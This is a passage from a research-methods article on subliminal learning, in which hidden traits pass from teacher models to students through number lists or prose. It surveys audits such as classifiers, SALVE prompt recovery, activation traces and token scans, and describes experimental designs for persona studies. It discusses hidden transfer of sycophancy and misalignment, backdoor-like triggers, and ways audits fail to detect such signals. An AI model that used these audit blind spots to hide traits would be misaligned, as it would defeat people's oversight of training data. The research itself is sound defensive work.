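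The classifier's most confident correct answers also show where to look for the difference. But a classifier will use any difference between the sets, including ones that don't affect the behavior under study. For the published number lists from *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, for example, the generation code used the same random seed for every request, so the first numbers clustered on a few values. Their entropy was 6.7 bits, equivalent to about 100 equally likely values. In lists generated without a shared seed, it was 9.6 bits, equivalent to nearly 800. A classifier could separate the two kinds of list by the first number alone, even if the teachers had identical preferences. The reduced variety might weaken transfer, but it would not make a student prefer cats.

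Students may learn a difference between datasets without any change in their measured behavior. When teachers steered with random vectors wrote the data, students became better at predicting the teachers' text but showed no new trait. Being able to tell two datasets apart therefore proves that they differ, but not that they affect students differently.

If a classifier does no better than chance at telling two training sets apart, that is also weak evidence that they match, because the classifier may be too simple to detect the difference. For example, a classifier that only counts words cannot distinguish a set of number lists from a copy with the numbers rearranged, even though rearranging them removes most of the hidden trait transmission.

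The difference may also be too small to detect in single responses. Suppose one teacher begins 52% of its lists with an odd number and the other begins 50% that way. The best possible classifier using this clue is right 51% of the time. Lopez-Paz and Oquab give the chance of detecting an accuracy of $1/2 + \varepsilon$ as approximately

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon\sqrt{n} - z/2}{\sqrt{1/4 - \varepsilon^2}}\right),$$

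where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $z = 1.645$ for a 5% significance level. With 1,000 held-out lists, the chance is 16%. Reaching 80% would take about 15,500. Yet over a training set of 10,000 lists, the same small bias typically favors the first teacher over the second by about 3,000 to 1. Training can accumulate the clue across the whole dataset, whereas the classifier has to judge one list at a time.

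Some of this weakness comes from counting only whether the classifier is right or wrong. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) notes that accuracy is a coarse statistic and that the test cannot reuse the responses the classifier was trained on. Using the classifier's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no decisions keeps more information.

When the two training sets share prompts, answers to the same prompt are not independent, so the normal approximation may be wrong. Researchers can instead randomly swap the arm labels within each prompt and retrain the classifier, repeating this many times to see how often it reaches the original accuracy. They should also hold out whole prompts for testing.

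If filtering has left the arms with different prompts, a classifier may recognize the prompts and learn nothing about the responses. *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (2024) corrects for this by weighting. Let $r(x)$ be how many times as common prompt $x$ is in arm 1 as in arm 2. If the responses to any given prompt have the same distribution in both arms, every classifier satisfies

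$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,P_1(\text{guess } 1) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,E_2\big[r(x)\,\mathbf{1}(\text{guess } 2)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2},$$

where the subscripts show which arm the example comes from. Estimating $r(x)$ is difficult for free text, so it is usually easier to keep only the prompts that survive in both arms.

### Scores for a suspected trait

The likelihood score and the persona projection both test for a particular trait, so a difference between the arms' averages is easier to interpret than a classifier's success. Persona researchers have a natural trait to test for, because they wrote the persona prompt. They can compare the difference between the arms with the differences between random halves of a single arm, which show how much the average varies by chance.

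Differences in the likelihood score matter because the score predicts how strongly number lists transmit a trait within one model. When Shah and colleagues trained students on only the 10,000 lowest-scoring lists, most of the animal preferences hardly transferred.

The score can distinguish sets of prompts without responses. In another experiment, students wrote their own responses to English prompts and trained on the probabilities a teacher assigned to each token. The teacher was instructed to answer in another language, but the researchers set its probabilities for tokens in that language to zero. They ranked 5,000 prompts by how much the instruction changed the teacher's probability for the first token of the response. After training on the top 50 prompts, a Llama student answered new English prompts in Hindi 83% of the time. The rate was 44% for 50 random prompts and zero for the bottom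 50. All three sets were ordinary English requests from the same collection.

Researchers can't use either score to detect a trait they didn't think to test. For example, training a sarcastic model also increased malevolence, but researchers would have had little reason to compute a score for that trait.

One could also look for unsuspected traits in the base model's internal response to the data. Hadley and Gultepe ran untrained models on 512 lists from a steered teacher and 512 from an unbiased one, compared the average activations, and found no trace of the animal. They also computed average gradients, which show how training on the lists would first push the activations. For steered teachers, these pointed partly along the teacher's steering vector, clearly in Gemma and less so in Llama. But the match was too weak to identify the animal unless the researchers already had the right vector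 to compare against. For prompted teachers, the kind most persona studies use, they found nothing with either method.

### Recovering the prompt behind a dataset

The average likelihood score measures how much a given prompt lowers the model's prediction error, or loss, on a dataset. Someone who has no particular trait in mind could therefore search for the prompt that lowers the loss most. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (September 2026), Hu, Koyejo and Potts developed a method for this search called SALVE (Search-Aided Latent Verbalization).

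Suppose a model with system prompt $s^*$ wrote responses $y$ to prompts $x$. The same model's expected loss on those responses under another system prompt $s$ is

$$L(s) = E\big[-\log P(y \mid x, s)\big].$$

Adding and subtracting $\log P(y \mid x, s^*)$ splits this into two parts:

$$L(s) = \underbrace{E_x\big[H(P(\cdot \mid x, s^*))\big]}_{\text{randomness of the responses}} + \underbrace{E_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(\cdot \mid x, s^*)\,\|\,P(\cdot \mid x, s)\big)\big]}_{\text{cost of using the wrong prompt}}.$$

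The entropy $H$ does not depend on $s$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is never negative, and it is zero when $s = s^*$. Therefore, no system prompt can have a lower expected loss than the one that generated the data.

The earlier example of a teacher that begins 60% of its lists with an odd number shows how this works for a single choice:

| Candidate prompt | Odd starts under that prompt | Expected loss |
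|---|---|---|
| the generating prompt | 60% | 0.673 |
| a neutral prompt | 50% | 0.693 |
| an exaggerated version | 70% | 0.696 |

A prompt that makes the trait too strong fits the data no better than one that leaves it out.

There are too many possible prompts to try them all, so SALVE begins with a soft prompt. Language models convert each token into a vector, called an embedding, before processing it. SALVE replaces the system prompt's embeddings with 128 vectors that need not correspond to any words. It then adjusts these vectors by gradient descent to lower the loss, while keeping the model's weights fixed.

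The resulting vectors are unreadable, so SALVE turns them into text by leaving them in the system prompt's position and asking the model to repeat its system prompt. This works surprisingly often, but the model may return a generic line about being a helpful assistant.

A beam search makes this step more reliable. It builds the text one sentence at a time:

1. Starting from four copies of an empty prompt, the model proposes 16 possible next sentences for each.
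2. SALVE tries each of the 64 resulting texts as an ordinary system prompt and measures the loss on 256 training examples.
3. It keeps the four texts with the lowest loss and extends them in the next round.

After 12 rounds, the search returns the text with the lowest loss from any round. It works because the loss of the opening sentences usually predicts the loss of the full prompt.

Hu and colleagues tested SALVE on number lists from Qwen2.5-7B teachers that loved cats, dogs, eagles or owls, with five runs per animal.

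| Method | Recovered prompts naming the animal | Loss on held-out lists |
|---|---|---|
| SALVE | 18 of 20 | 0.437 |
| LARGO, an earlier method using soft prompts | 7 of 20 | 0.449 |
| Six methods that search over tokens or relaxed versions of them | 0 of 20 each | 0.452 to 0.558 |
| A language model proposing prompts | 0 of 20 | 0.551 |
| The true generating prompt | | 0.410 |
| No system prompt | | 0.523 |

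SALVE reduced the loss about three quarters as much as the true prompt did. Given SALVE's recovered prompts, the untrained model named the animal 88% of the time. Some other methods lowered the loss nearly as much but returned gibberish, so a low loss does not guarantee a readable result. Generating the same number of complete candidates and keeping the best one also gave 18 of 20, so the beam search was not essential in this test, though it found more readable prompts in harder settings.

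SALVE could also recover the teacher's animal from the training data of Llama students whose preferences barely changed under the usual LoRA recipe. The researchers then changed the recipe so that learning from the lists was more like learning a new system prompt. They either added 16 meaningless tokens to the student's system prompt or trained only the student's embedding matrix. With either change, Llama students acquired the teacher's preference.

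The proof rests on assumptions that real datasets only partly satisfy:

- The model used in the search must be the one that wrote the data, and a system prompt must have caused the trait.
- The teacher must sample from its full distribution at temperature 1, and nobody may filter the responses by content or format.
- The result concerns the average over unlimited data. On a finite dataset, some other prompt may fit slightly better.
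- The true prompt is the only best one if different prompts always produce different probabilities. The argument for this treats weights as exact real numbers, whereas computers round them.

Even when all of this holds, a prompt with nearly the lowest loss is not guaranteed to mean nearly the same as the true prompt, although in experiments it usually does.

SALVE still worked to some extent when the assumptions failed. As the researchers replaced more of the biased lists with unrelated ones, SALVE stopped naming the animal at about the same dilution at which students stopped acquiring the preference. It was much less reliable with steered teachers. In about a third of those runs, the search evaluated a text that named the animal but selected another with a lower loss.

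They also tried SALVE on preference pairs selected for sycophancy or misalignment. A second model read each recovered prompt and guessed five changes in behavior. For almost every student model, at least one of three runs produced a prompt that usually led to a correct guess, while prompts from random pairs almost never did. Some recovered prompts contained invented details, such as a promise to be judgmental about carbs in one for sycophancy.

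To compare two arms, researchers can run SALVE several times on each and give the recovered prompts to a judge who does not know which arm they came from. This is most informative when they expect no difference, for example between answers that passed two different filters. If prompts from one arm repeatedly mention caution and those from the other never do, the arms probably differ in that respect. Even if all the prompts are generic, a weaker trait could be present, because a single short prompt can describe only a dataset's most prominent effects. So far, SALVE has been tested only on datasets built to contain a hidden effect, and a persona arm has many visible features that could fill the recovered prompt.

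### What the trained students have learned

Training a student on each arm measures the effect directly, but one dataset per arm is not enough. Nief and colleagues usually generated data with six random seeds and found that the generation seed influenced transfer much more than the training seed did. Two datasets from the same teacher and prompt can therefore produce noticeably different students. Researchers need to know how large that variation is to tell whether a difference between the arms exceeds it.

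A student's internal activations can reveal what it learned even when its answers do not. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran 10,000 unrelated web texts through models before and after fine-tuning. For each of the first five tokens, they averaged the difference between the two models' activations in a middle layer. To interpret this difference, they inserted it into a prompt that has the model repeat words and recorded which words came out. They also added it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answered ordinary requests.

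For a student trained on a cat-loving teacher's numbers, the words included "cat" and "kitty". When the researchers added the difference and asked the student for a joke about a barista and a physicist, its joke included a coffee for cat lovers.

A model acting as an investigator received these results, could ask the models five questions, and had to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning. It identified the broad subject for 91% of 33 fine-tuned models. An investigator that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with 50 questions. However, only one of the 33 was trained on number lists. The others were trained on false facts, harmful advice or a word-guessing game, where the subject is openly visible in the training text.

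By contrast, Hadley and Gultepe found few readable traces in students trained on the output of prompted teachers. They used other models, averaged over number lists instead of web text, and read the result with a different technique, so the two findings do not contradict each other. Together they suggest that a readable trace is good evidence that the training sets differ, but that failing to find one is little evidence that they match.

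The traces also fade when the training data are more varied. When Minder and colleagues mixed documents about false facts with an equal amount of ordinary text, the investigator could no longer reliably identify the subject. Broad chat training left few or no detectable traces. Persona data covering many subjects are more like chat data than like 40,000 documents about one false fact, so finding no traces in a model trained on persona data would be weak evidence that the training sets match.

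If a teacher has written datasets on several subjects, researchers can train on each one and look for what the weight changes have in common. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) does this without naming a trait in advance. It assumes that the hidden trait shifts the weights in the same direction every time, more consistently than any skill does, and that changes specific to each task cancel out. If the trait dominates the shared part, averaging the changes approximately recovers the trait's direction.

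The method also assumes that the trait's strength is uncorrelated with the skills each dataset teaches. This is reasonable for a love of owls in a dataset of code, but doubtful for a persona such as "honest and careful", which affects how the teacher approaches a hard medical question more than how it adds two numbers.

### Testing many traits at once

Fine-tuning often shifts several preferences together, whatever the teacher's trait. A confusion matrix helps separate these general shifts from the specific effect of each dataset. To build one, researchers train one student for each of several teacher traits and test every student for every trait. The numbers below are invented and show the change in percentage points from the model before fine-tuning.

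| Student's teacher | Names owls | Names cats | Names wolves |
|---|---|---|---|
| owl-loving | +12 | +3 | +4 |
| cat-loving | +2 | +10 | +5 |
| wolf-loving | +1 | +2 | +6 |

The wolf-loving teacher's student shifted 6 points toward wolves, but the other two students shifted almost as much. Most of the shift may therefore come from training on numbers in general rather than from the teacher's preference for wolves.

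Let $y_{ij}$ be the change in trait $j$ for the student whose teacher had trait $i$. A simple statistical model for the table is

$$y_{ij} = \mu + a_i + b_j + \gamma\,\mathbf{1}(i = j) + \text{noise},$$

where $\mu$ is the overall level, $a_i$ is the student's general tendency to score high, and $b_j$ is the trait's tendency to rise in every student. The remaining term, $\gamma$, is the extra change when the tested trait is the teacher's own. In a complete table, the estimate of $\gamma$ is the average on the diagonal minus the average off it, here $9.3 - 2.8 = 6.5$ points.

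A small trial used Pythia-410M, an open model without chat training. Three students trained on preference pairs selected for a leaning toward business, politics or entertainment. The estimate of $\gamma$ was 0.15 on the classifier's scale, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.06 to 0.24. A follow-up tested the entertainment trait on five versions of the model that differed in random seed. Only two of the five showed much ability to pass on or acquire the trait. A team whose base model resembled the other three might miss a difference between two datasets that would strongly affect a sister model.

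For a persona ablation, researchers can test students from both arms for a long list of traits, including ones that the persona description never mentions. This could have revealed the link between sarcasm and malevolence. But with 50 independent traits and a 5% significance level for each, the chance of falsely finding at least one difference between two equivalent arms is 92%. Testing each trait at 0.1% keeps the overall chance below 5% but makes small real differences harder to find. Retesting any surprising result on freshly trained students is a better use of the budget than adding more traits.

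### Probabilities before answers

Counting a model's answers can miss a trait that is already measurable in its probabilities. During one full fine-tuning run on 500,000 lists from a cat-loving teacher, the student's rate of naming cats stayed near zero for about a thousand steps and then rose abruptly. However, when given the beginning of an answer, such as "I would be a", the student assigned a probability to "cat" as the next token that had been rising smoothly from the start.

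The sampling settings probably explain the delay. Many models, including this one, sample only from their most probable tokens. If the limit is the top 20 tokens, or the fewest top tokens whose probabilities add up to 80%, a token outside that group never appears. Its probability could rise from 0.01% to 1% without changing any answers. A study that stopped training just before the jump would have reported no transfer.

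Most persona traits do not correspond to a single token, so researchers can write pairs of responses to the same request, one in character and one not, and compare how strongly each student favors the in-character one. This method also needs fewer test prompts, because each prompt gives a continuous measurement instead of a yes or no. But a shift in probabilities may be too small to change what the model does, so the method cannot replace a behavioral test.

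### The signal's location determines which audits work

Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, tested the same two audits on traits that reach the student in different ways. The first, run before training, compares the direction of the student's first weight update with the direction in which the teacher's weights moved when it acquired the trait. The second scans the trained student for tokens that are unusually probable compared with students trained without any trait.

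| How the trait reaches the student | First-update check | Token scan |
|---|---|---|
| hidden layers of a small image classifier | predicts transfer almost perfectly | not applicable |
| related tokens in a language model's vocabulary | works in one model family, fails in another | finds the trait reliably |
| a language model's internal processing | too weak to set a threshold | detects something unusual but cannot identify it |

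For the vocabulary traits, Madl trained teachers to favor a word such as "seven" and excluded that word from the student's training loss. The teachers also gave more probability to "eight" and "nine", which the model represents similarly to "seven". A student that learned to favor "eight" and "nine" also came to favor "seven", whose probability rose from less than 0.01% to about 50%.

On these traits, the first-update check separated strong from weak transfer well in Pythia-1B but did no better than chance in a Qwen model. At a threshold that falsely flagged 20% of the harmless Qwen cases, it missed 70% of the harmful ones. In another test, the student started from a separately trained version of Pythia, and its score was a quarter of the score for a student that shared the teacher's starting weights. A score that low would normally suggest safety, but the trait transferred fully.

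To test sycophancy, Madl trained a Gemma teacher to agree with users' false claims, then excluded words of agreement and correction from the student's loss. The student still acquired 63% of the teacher's effect. Also excluding closely related words reduced this only to 59%, while the same step had cut a vocabulary trait from 49% to 3%. The token scan flagged the sycophantic student as unusual, but no flagged token corresponded to sycophancy, and removing the flagged tokens' influence did not change the behavior.

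This is a controlled demonstration with about 20 test facts, and the students learned from the teacher's full probabilities. The training prompts also contained factual claims, so the data had some connection to the trait. Still, honesty and caution depend on the situation, which makes them more like sycophancy than like a favorite word. A token scan that works well on animal preferences is therefore poor evidence that two persona arms match.

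### Why passing every test is not proof

No finite set of tests can check for every difference, however sensitive each test is. Two students could give identical answers to a million test prompts and still differ on any prompt containing a word that none of the million included, as the French backdoor illustrates. Tests of the data can also miss differences, because many different datasets share the same value for any summary of a large dataset.

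Sampling adds uncertainty even for a behavior that researchers do test. Suppose the students from each arm misbehave in exactly 140 of 1,000 independent responses. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in their rates runs from about −3 to +3 percentage points. For comparison, the whole stated-persona effect in the worked example was 4 points. More responses would narrow the interval but never to zero width, so researchers can at most show that the difference is smaller than a margin they chose in advance.

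A test that finds equal effects on one student under one recipe also doesn't show whether the effects would be equal for other students or recipes. In the SALVE experiments, such a test on the Llama students would probably have found equal effects until the researchers changed the recipe.

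## Designs that work when matching is uncertain

No test can prove that two arms match, so researchers do better to vary the suspected differences deliberately and measure the effect of each. In persona training, the main suspected differences are the teacher's persona prompt and the sentences that state the persona. Four arms, one for each combination, are enough to vary the two independently.

### A two-by-two design

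| | Teacher without the persona prompt | Teacher with the persona prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Text does not state the persona | $p_{00}$ | $p_{01}$ |
| Text states the persona | $p_{10}$ | $p_{11}$ |

As in the earlier worked example, each entry is a student's rate of misbehavior in percent. With all four rates, researchers can estimate three quantities:

- the stated-persona effect, averaged over both teachers: $\tfrac12\big[(p_{00}-p_{10})+(p_{01}-p_{11})\big]$
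- the teacher effect, averaged over both kinds of text: $\tfrac12\big[(p_{00}-p_{01})+(p_{10}-p_{11})\big]$
- their interaction: $(p_{00}-p_{10})-(p_{01}-p_{11})$

The interaction measures how much more the statements lower misbehavior in the unprompted teacher's text than in the persona-prompted teacher's. If the missing arm of the worked example were 20%, the stated-persona effect would average 6 points, the teacher effect would average 12, and the interaction would be 4. When the interaction is this large relative to the effects, the averages describe neither teacher's text well, so researchers should also report the separate differences that were averaged.

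The teacher effect still includes both the visible influence of the persona prompt, such as better reasons, and any hidden signal. Separating the two requires further controls.

### Producing the text for each arm

A research group could produce the four training sets as follows:

1. Have one model answer the same prompts with and without the persona prompt. Use the same sampling settings, and tell the model both times not to describe itself.
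2. If either answer to a prompt contains a self-description or fails another filter, drop that prompt from every arm.
3. Write a fixed collection of persona statements without using the persona-prompted teacher.
4. For the two arms that state the persona, insert the same statement at the same place in both teachers' answers.
5. For the other two arms, insert a sentence of similar length that has nothing to do with the persona, such as a remark about the answer's format.
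6. Train all the students with the same recipe.

If the persona-prompted teacher wrote the statements, they could carry its signal into the arm meant to be free of it. The neutral sentences avoid the deletion control's problem of having damaged text in only one arm. The drawback of dropping prompts is that the remaining ones may be those on which the persona matters least.

The arm that adds persona statements to the unprompted teacher's answers is the hardest to produce, because the statements may contradict the answers. For example, "I always admit uncertainty" may appear in an answer that sounds far too sure. A student trained on such contradictions could learn that the statements mean little, which would shrink the measured effect. Researchers can avoid contradictions within an answer by putting the statements in separate documents and using the same documents in both arms that include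 statements.

Maiya and colleagues' pipeline is already divided this way. Its distillation stage could supply answers written with and without the constitution. The fixed documents would replace the reflections that a partly trained student writes in the introspection stage.

The letter-counting experiment by Dubiński and colleagues is a good template for the teacher comparison. Its two students were trained with the same prompts, settings and seed. Only the model that wrote their training answers differed, and the students ended up 17.5 points apart.

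Researchers should also use the same method throughout to give the teacher its persona. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) compares teachers that were steered or prompted to favor some target while writing ordinary answers. The steered teachers' unfiltered answers expressed this opinion openly, yet they influenced students less than the prompted teachers' filtered answers did. How openly a text shows a trait is therefore a poor guide to how strongly students trained on it will pick up the trait.

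In this design, each generated set of answers yields two training sets, one with persona statements and one with neutral sentences. Researchers can take the difference between the two students' results for each set of answers before averaging, which cancels much of the variation between sets. Suppose each teacher writes six sets and these differences have a standard deviation of 3 points. The standard error of the average stated-persona effect is then $3/\sqrt{12} \approx 0.9$ points, and that of the interaction is $3\sqrt{1/6+1/6} \approx 1.7$ points. Estimating the interaction as precisely as the average effect would take four times as many sets. The teacher effect benefits much less from this pairing, because the two teachers always write different text.

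### Identical replies in a changed context

Researchers can remove the teacher effect by training every student on identical replies and changing only what comes before them. The teaching control for insecure code worked this way. In a persona study, the system prompt could describe the persona in one arm and something irrelevant in the other, with the same replies in both.

The context can still change how much of a hidden signal a student shows. Nief and colleagues trained and tested students with a system prompt that named either Qwen or Claude. At LoRA rank 8, students of a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in 20.8% of answers with the Qwen prompt and 65.6% with the Claude prompt. For students of a cat-loving teacher, the rate of cat answers was 39.0% with the Qwen prompt and 0.7% with the Claude prompt. The untrained model's preferences may differ between the two prompts, which would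 explain some of these differences.

A description in the prompt can also weaken what the student learns. In the Spanish and capital letters experiment, training with a line that explained the Spanish kept the student from using Spanish when the line was absent. A persona description might likewise lead a student to behave well only when told to. Researchers should therefore test both students with the persona description, with the irrelevant description and with neither.

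### Placebo personas

Any persona prompt could affect the teacher, whatever it says. To check this, researchers can add an arm whose persona is irrelevant to the outcome, such as an assistant with an interest in maritime history. This placebo prompt needs to be of similar length, contain the same number of self-descriptions and go through the same pipeline. If the placebo persona lowers misbehavior as much as the honest and careful persona does, the reduction is not due to honesty and care.

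A persona that has no effect on the outcome is hard to find. The sarcastic persona raised malevolence scores, and *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* suggests that such side effects are common. The researchers gave teachers preferences for particular cities, animals and colors, then measured how training on their unrelated output changed the probability of 30 possible answers. In 678 of 900 cases, some other answer gained more than the teacher's own preference. In 508, a closely related answer gained more. For example, a teacher that preferred emerald raised "green" more than "emerald". The gains are relative to the untrained model, so an answer can gain the most and still be rare.

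Even data from a teacher with no added preference can shift a student's traits. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, tracked the probabilities of animal names while students trained on such data. Some rose, some fell, and some spiked and then fell back. Names that were more probable at the start fluctuated more, with correlations of 0.83 for math reasoning and 0.87 for number lists. Researchers should therefore compare a persona arm with its placebo at several points in training, especially if the base model already shows the outcome often.

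Placebo text in a prompt can also have an effect. *FinPersona-Bench* (2026) tests whether AI agents keep to assigned personas while managing simulated investments. Some agents received a placebo notice that the portfolio values were hypothetical, and others received a memory text related to their assigned mandate. The notice had a small but statistically significant effect on how well the agents kept to their personas ($p = 0.041$). The memory text had much larger effects, but they went in opposite directions for different personas and canceled out in the average. A study with several personas should therefore report results for each one separately.

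A single placebo persona can be unrepresentative, so three or four dissimilar ones are safer. The spread of their results shows how much an arbitrary persona changes the outcome, and the persona under study should have a clearly larger effect.

### Students from another model family

Training a second student from an unrelated model family helps show how much of the teacher effect depends on a model-specific signal. But a weaker effect in the second student is hard to interpret, because that student may learn less from any data.

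Training the second student on the task directly, as in the letter-counting experiment, shows whether it can learn at all. A persona study can go further by using two teachers and two students from the same two families. Let $y_{ij}$ be the teacher effect when family $i$ supplies the teacher and family $j$ the student. The advantage of sharing a family is

$$\tfrac12\big[(y_{AA}+y_{BB})-(y_{AB}+y_{BA})\big].$$

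Suppose the effects, in percentage points, are as follows:

| | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher A | 14 | 6 |
| Teacher B | 9 | 7 |

With only teacher A, the drop from 14 to 6 would suggest that a model-specific signal accounts for 8 points. But student B also learns less than student A from teacher B. After allowing for differences between the teachers and between the students, the formula gives an advantage of 3 points. It assumes these differences are additive, which may not hold if one student's rate of misbehavior is already near zero.

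A small advantage for students from the teacher's model family does not rule out a hidden signal that works in both families, like the faint one Feng and colleagues found between Qwen and Llama. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* reports transfer in both directions between Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, which differ in size and so cannot share starting weights. When students instead learned from a teacher's feedback on the students' outputs, those built on the same model as the teacher had no consistent advantage over the others.

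The choice of unrelated student matters as well. Nief and colleagues found almost no transfer through number lists in Llama 3.1-8B, even when the teacher was also Llama. But in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, the same model acquired a preference for tigers from everyday text that a Llama with that preference had paraphrased. A null result with numbers therefore does not show that a student is resistant to hidden signals in prose and safe to use as a control.

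### Mixed teachers and paraphrased prompts

According to *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, paraphrasing the prompts in the training data mostly suppresses the transfer of preferences through number lists. So does mixing lists from Qwen and Gemma teachers that have the same preference. Mixing probably works because each model links the preference to different numbers, so lists from the unrelated teacher are mostly noise to the student.

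Neither result necessarily holds for prose. Yanagisawa and colleagues had teacher models that preferred a particular animal write out reasoning for math problems, then replaced the instructions around each problem with one of 5,184 paraphrases. Student models still acquired the preference in many of the model and animal combinations tested. This is a fairly mild form of paraphrasing because only the instructions changed, but it is also the easiest to apply to persona data.

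Mixing has a more basic limitation in prose, where different models express a persona in similar ways. If Qwen and Gemma are both prompted to be honest and careful, both will admit uncertainty more often, and a student can learn that from either. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes biases that pass between model families such as Gemma and GPT through open-ended text. It also shows that standard text embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as a list of numbers, can be used to identify the subject of such a bias. This is further evidence that at least some of these biases show up in what the text means.

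Mixing text from different teachers also dilutes an influence that only one of them has, but does not remove it. Suppose one teacher raises the probability of a word from 10% to 15% and another leaves it at 10%. A student trained on equal amounts of text from both will learn a probability of about 12.5%.

Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026), in *Defense via Consensus*, propose keeping only what the teachers agree on. In the simplest version, each possible next token gets the lowest probability that any teacher gives it, and these probabilities are then rescaled to add up to 1. In the example, the word would stay at about 10%. They tested a related rule on two teachers. Both had learned to end answers with a joke, but one had acquired a hidden preference for pandas and the other for eagles. A student trained on the consensus text ended 86% of its answers with a joke, and its preference for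 the two animals rose by only about half a percentage point in total. Training on the pooled data passed on more of the preferences.

This would help less in a persona study than it might seem. Every teacher in the persona arm has the same persona prompt, so the teachers would usefully agree on its visible effects. But Narang and colleagues made all their teachers from one base model. If several copies of a model receive the same persona prompt, they will also share whatever hidden signal the prompt produces, and the consensus will keep it. Teachers from different model families would avoid this, but their vocabularies usually differ, which makes comparing probabilities token by token difficult.

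### One rewriter for both arms

Another option is to have a third model rewrite the text of both arms in its own words. The rewriter should have no persona prompt, the same instructions for every text, and no information about which arm a text comes from. Rewriting replaces most of the original word choices, where a model-specific signal would lie.

Rewriting the examples preserves their meaning and any clues it contains. *Phantom Transfer* reports that a hidden opinion survived even when a different model paraphrased every example. If the teacher effect remains after rewriting, readable content is a likely explanation. If the effect shrinks, the cause is less clear, because the rewriter may have removed hidden signals, but it may also have flattened the tone and shortened the reasons that visibly convey the persona.

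The rewriter also adds its own influence. Gisler and colleagues had a dolphin-loving model paraphrase sentences that insulted dolphins, such as one calling their appearance bloated. Students trained on the paraphrases still named dolphins as their favorite 18.1 percentage points more often than students of a neutral paraphraser, nearly the same increase as with unrelated sentences. An influence this strong cancels out only if the rewriter is identical in both arms. A researcher who gives the rewriter the persona description in only one arm, perhaps to keep the text in character, brings back the teacher effect.

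### Human-written text

Text written by people contains no signal from a teacher model. People could write the persona statements at modest cost, and for a small study they could write the answers as well. For narrow tasks, template programs can also generate text without that signal, as in the experiment on assigning crews to voyages.

People who know the persona will still write differently, so the visible part of the teacher effect remains. The same people should therefore write for both arms, and researchers need to check that the writers do not use a language model. Using human text in one arm and model text in the other would be worse than using model text in both, because a student model usually assigns a higher probability to one kind of text than to the other.

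Human-written examples can still pass on a trait if a model chooses which ones to keep, as in logit-linear selection. A model's scores can also pass on a trait. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) trained a student only on its own outputs, each scored by a judge model. A hidden preference in the judge reached the student through the scores, and the transfer disappeared when the researchers removed the difference in rewards between judges. They detected no transfer from judges with the same preference but a different base model. A persona study should use the same judge with the same instructions in every arm, preferably a judge unrelated to the student.

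### A penalty is not a control

Yanagisawa and colleagues reduced hidden transfer by penalizing the student for moving away from the original model's probabilities early in training. When students trained on number lists, the average rise in an animal's probability fell from 3.0 to 0.2 percentage points. When they trained on math reasoning, it fell from 3.3 to 0.9, and the students kept nearly all of their improvement at math.

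Adding this penalty to every arm to remove hidden signals would probably weaken the visible effects of a persona too. In another experiment, the teacher wrote all its reasoning in French, which anyone could see. The penalty lowered the student's rate of French answers to English questions from 74.6% to 5.5%, the same as before training. Other penalties can make hidden transfer stronger, as Feng and colleagues found when they shrank the trained weights.

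### The dataset as the unit of replication

All of these comparisons need several independently generated datasets per arm. In the experiments by Nief and colleagues, the generation seed mattered much more than the training seed, so retraining on one dataset misses the larger source of variation.

Suppose students' results in one arm have a standard deviation of 6 points, or a variance of 36. Of that variance, 32 comes from generating the dataset and 4 from training. The table compares two ways of using six training runs.

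| Plan | True standard error of the arm's average |
|---|---|
| one dataset, six training runs | $\sqrt{32 + 4/6} \approx 5.7$ points |
| six datasets, one training run each | $\sqrt{36/6} \approx 2.4$ points |

The single-dataset plan also makes the estimate look more precise than it is. Its six students would differ by only about 2 points, so a researcher would calculate a standard error of $2/\sqrt6 \approx 0.8$ when the real one is 5.7. Asking each student more test questions does not help either. Gisler and colleagues calculated their confidence intervals from the variation among 50 questions, which is appropriate for describing those particular students but does not account for variation between datasets.

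The datasets must also be independent. If a researcher generated all six with one shared sampling seed, like the one that reduced the variety of the published number lists, the datasets would share many chance features, and agreement among the students trained on them would be weak evidence. Every request needs a different seed, both within and across datasets.

Replication takes little compute for small models. Nief and colleagues needed just under an hour on a single GPU to generate 10,000 number lists, train a 7-billion-parameter student and test it. At that rate, the 24 students of a two-by-two design with six datasets per teacher would take about a day. Persona data are longer and take more compute, so a group might run the full design on a small model and a reduced version on the model it cares about.

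### An equivalence test

To support a claim that two arms match in effect, researchers have to show that the difference between them is small. Failing to find a significant difference is not enough, because a study with very little data will usually fail to find one. In an equivalence test, researchers choose a margin before seeing the results and conclude that the arms are equivalent only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within it. This is the same as running two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one in each direction.

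In the two-by-two design, the natural comparison is between the two teachers' text without persona statements, $p_{00}-p_{01}$. With a standard deviation of 6 points between datasets and six datasets per arm, the standard error of the difference is

$$6\sqrt{\tfrac16+\tfrac16} \approx 3.5 \text{ points}.$$

Estimating two averages from 12 datasets leaves 10 degrees of freedom. The multiplier for a 90% interval is then 1.81, so the interval extends about 6.3 points to either side. Even if the two estimated averages were equal, an interval that wide could not establish that the true difference is within 5 points.

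Nine datasets per arm would narrow the interval to ±4.9, which passes only if the observed difference is almost exactly zero. Researchers need about 26 per arm for an 80% chance of passing when the arms really are equal.

Pairing can reduce this number. If the datasets in each pair share their prompts and their results correlate at 0.5, the standard error with six pairs falls to 2.4 points and the interval to ±4.9. Nobody has established how strong that correlation is for persona data, so a pilot study should measure it first.

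The margin also has to be small compared with the effect under study. In the worked example, stating the persona had an effect of 4 points, so showing that the background texts match to within 5 points would leave room for a mismatch larger than the effect. A margin of 2 points would be more useful, but at this level of variation it would take more than 150 datasets per arm. For small effects, inserting the same statements into the same text is much more practical than proving that two different texts are equivalent.

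### What to report before calling two sets matched

Readers can judge a claim of matching only if a paper reports at least the following:

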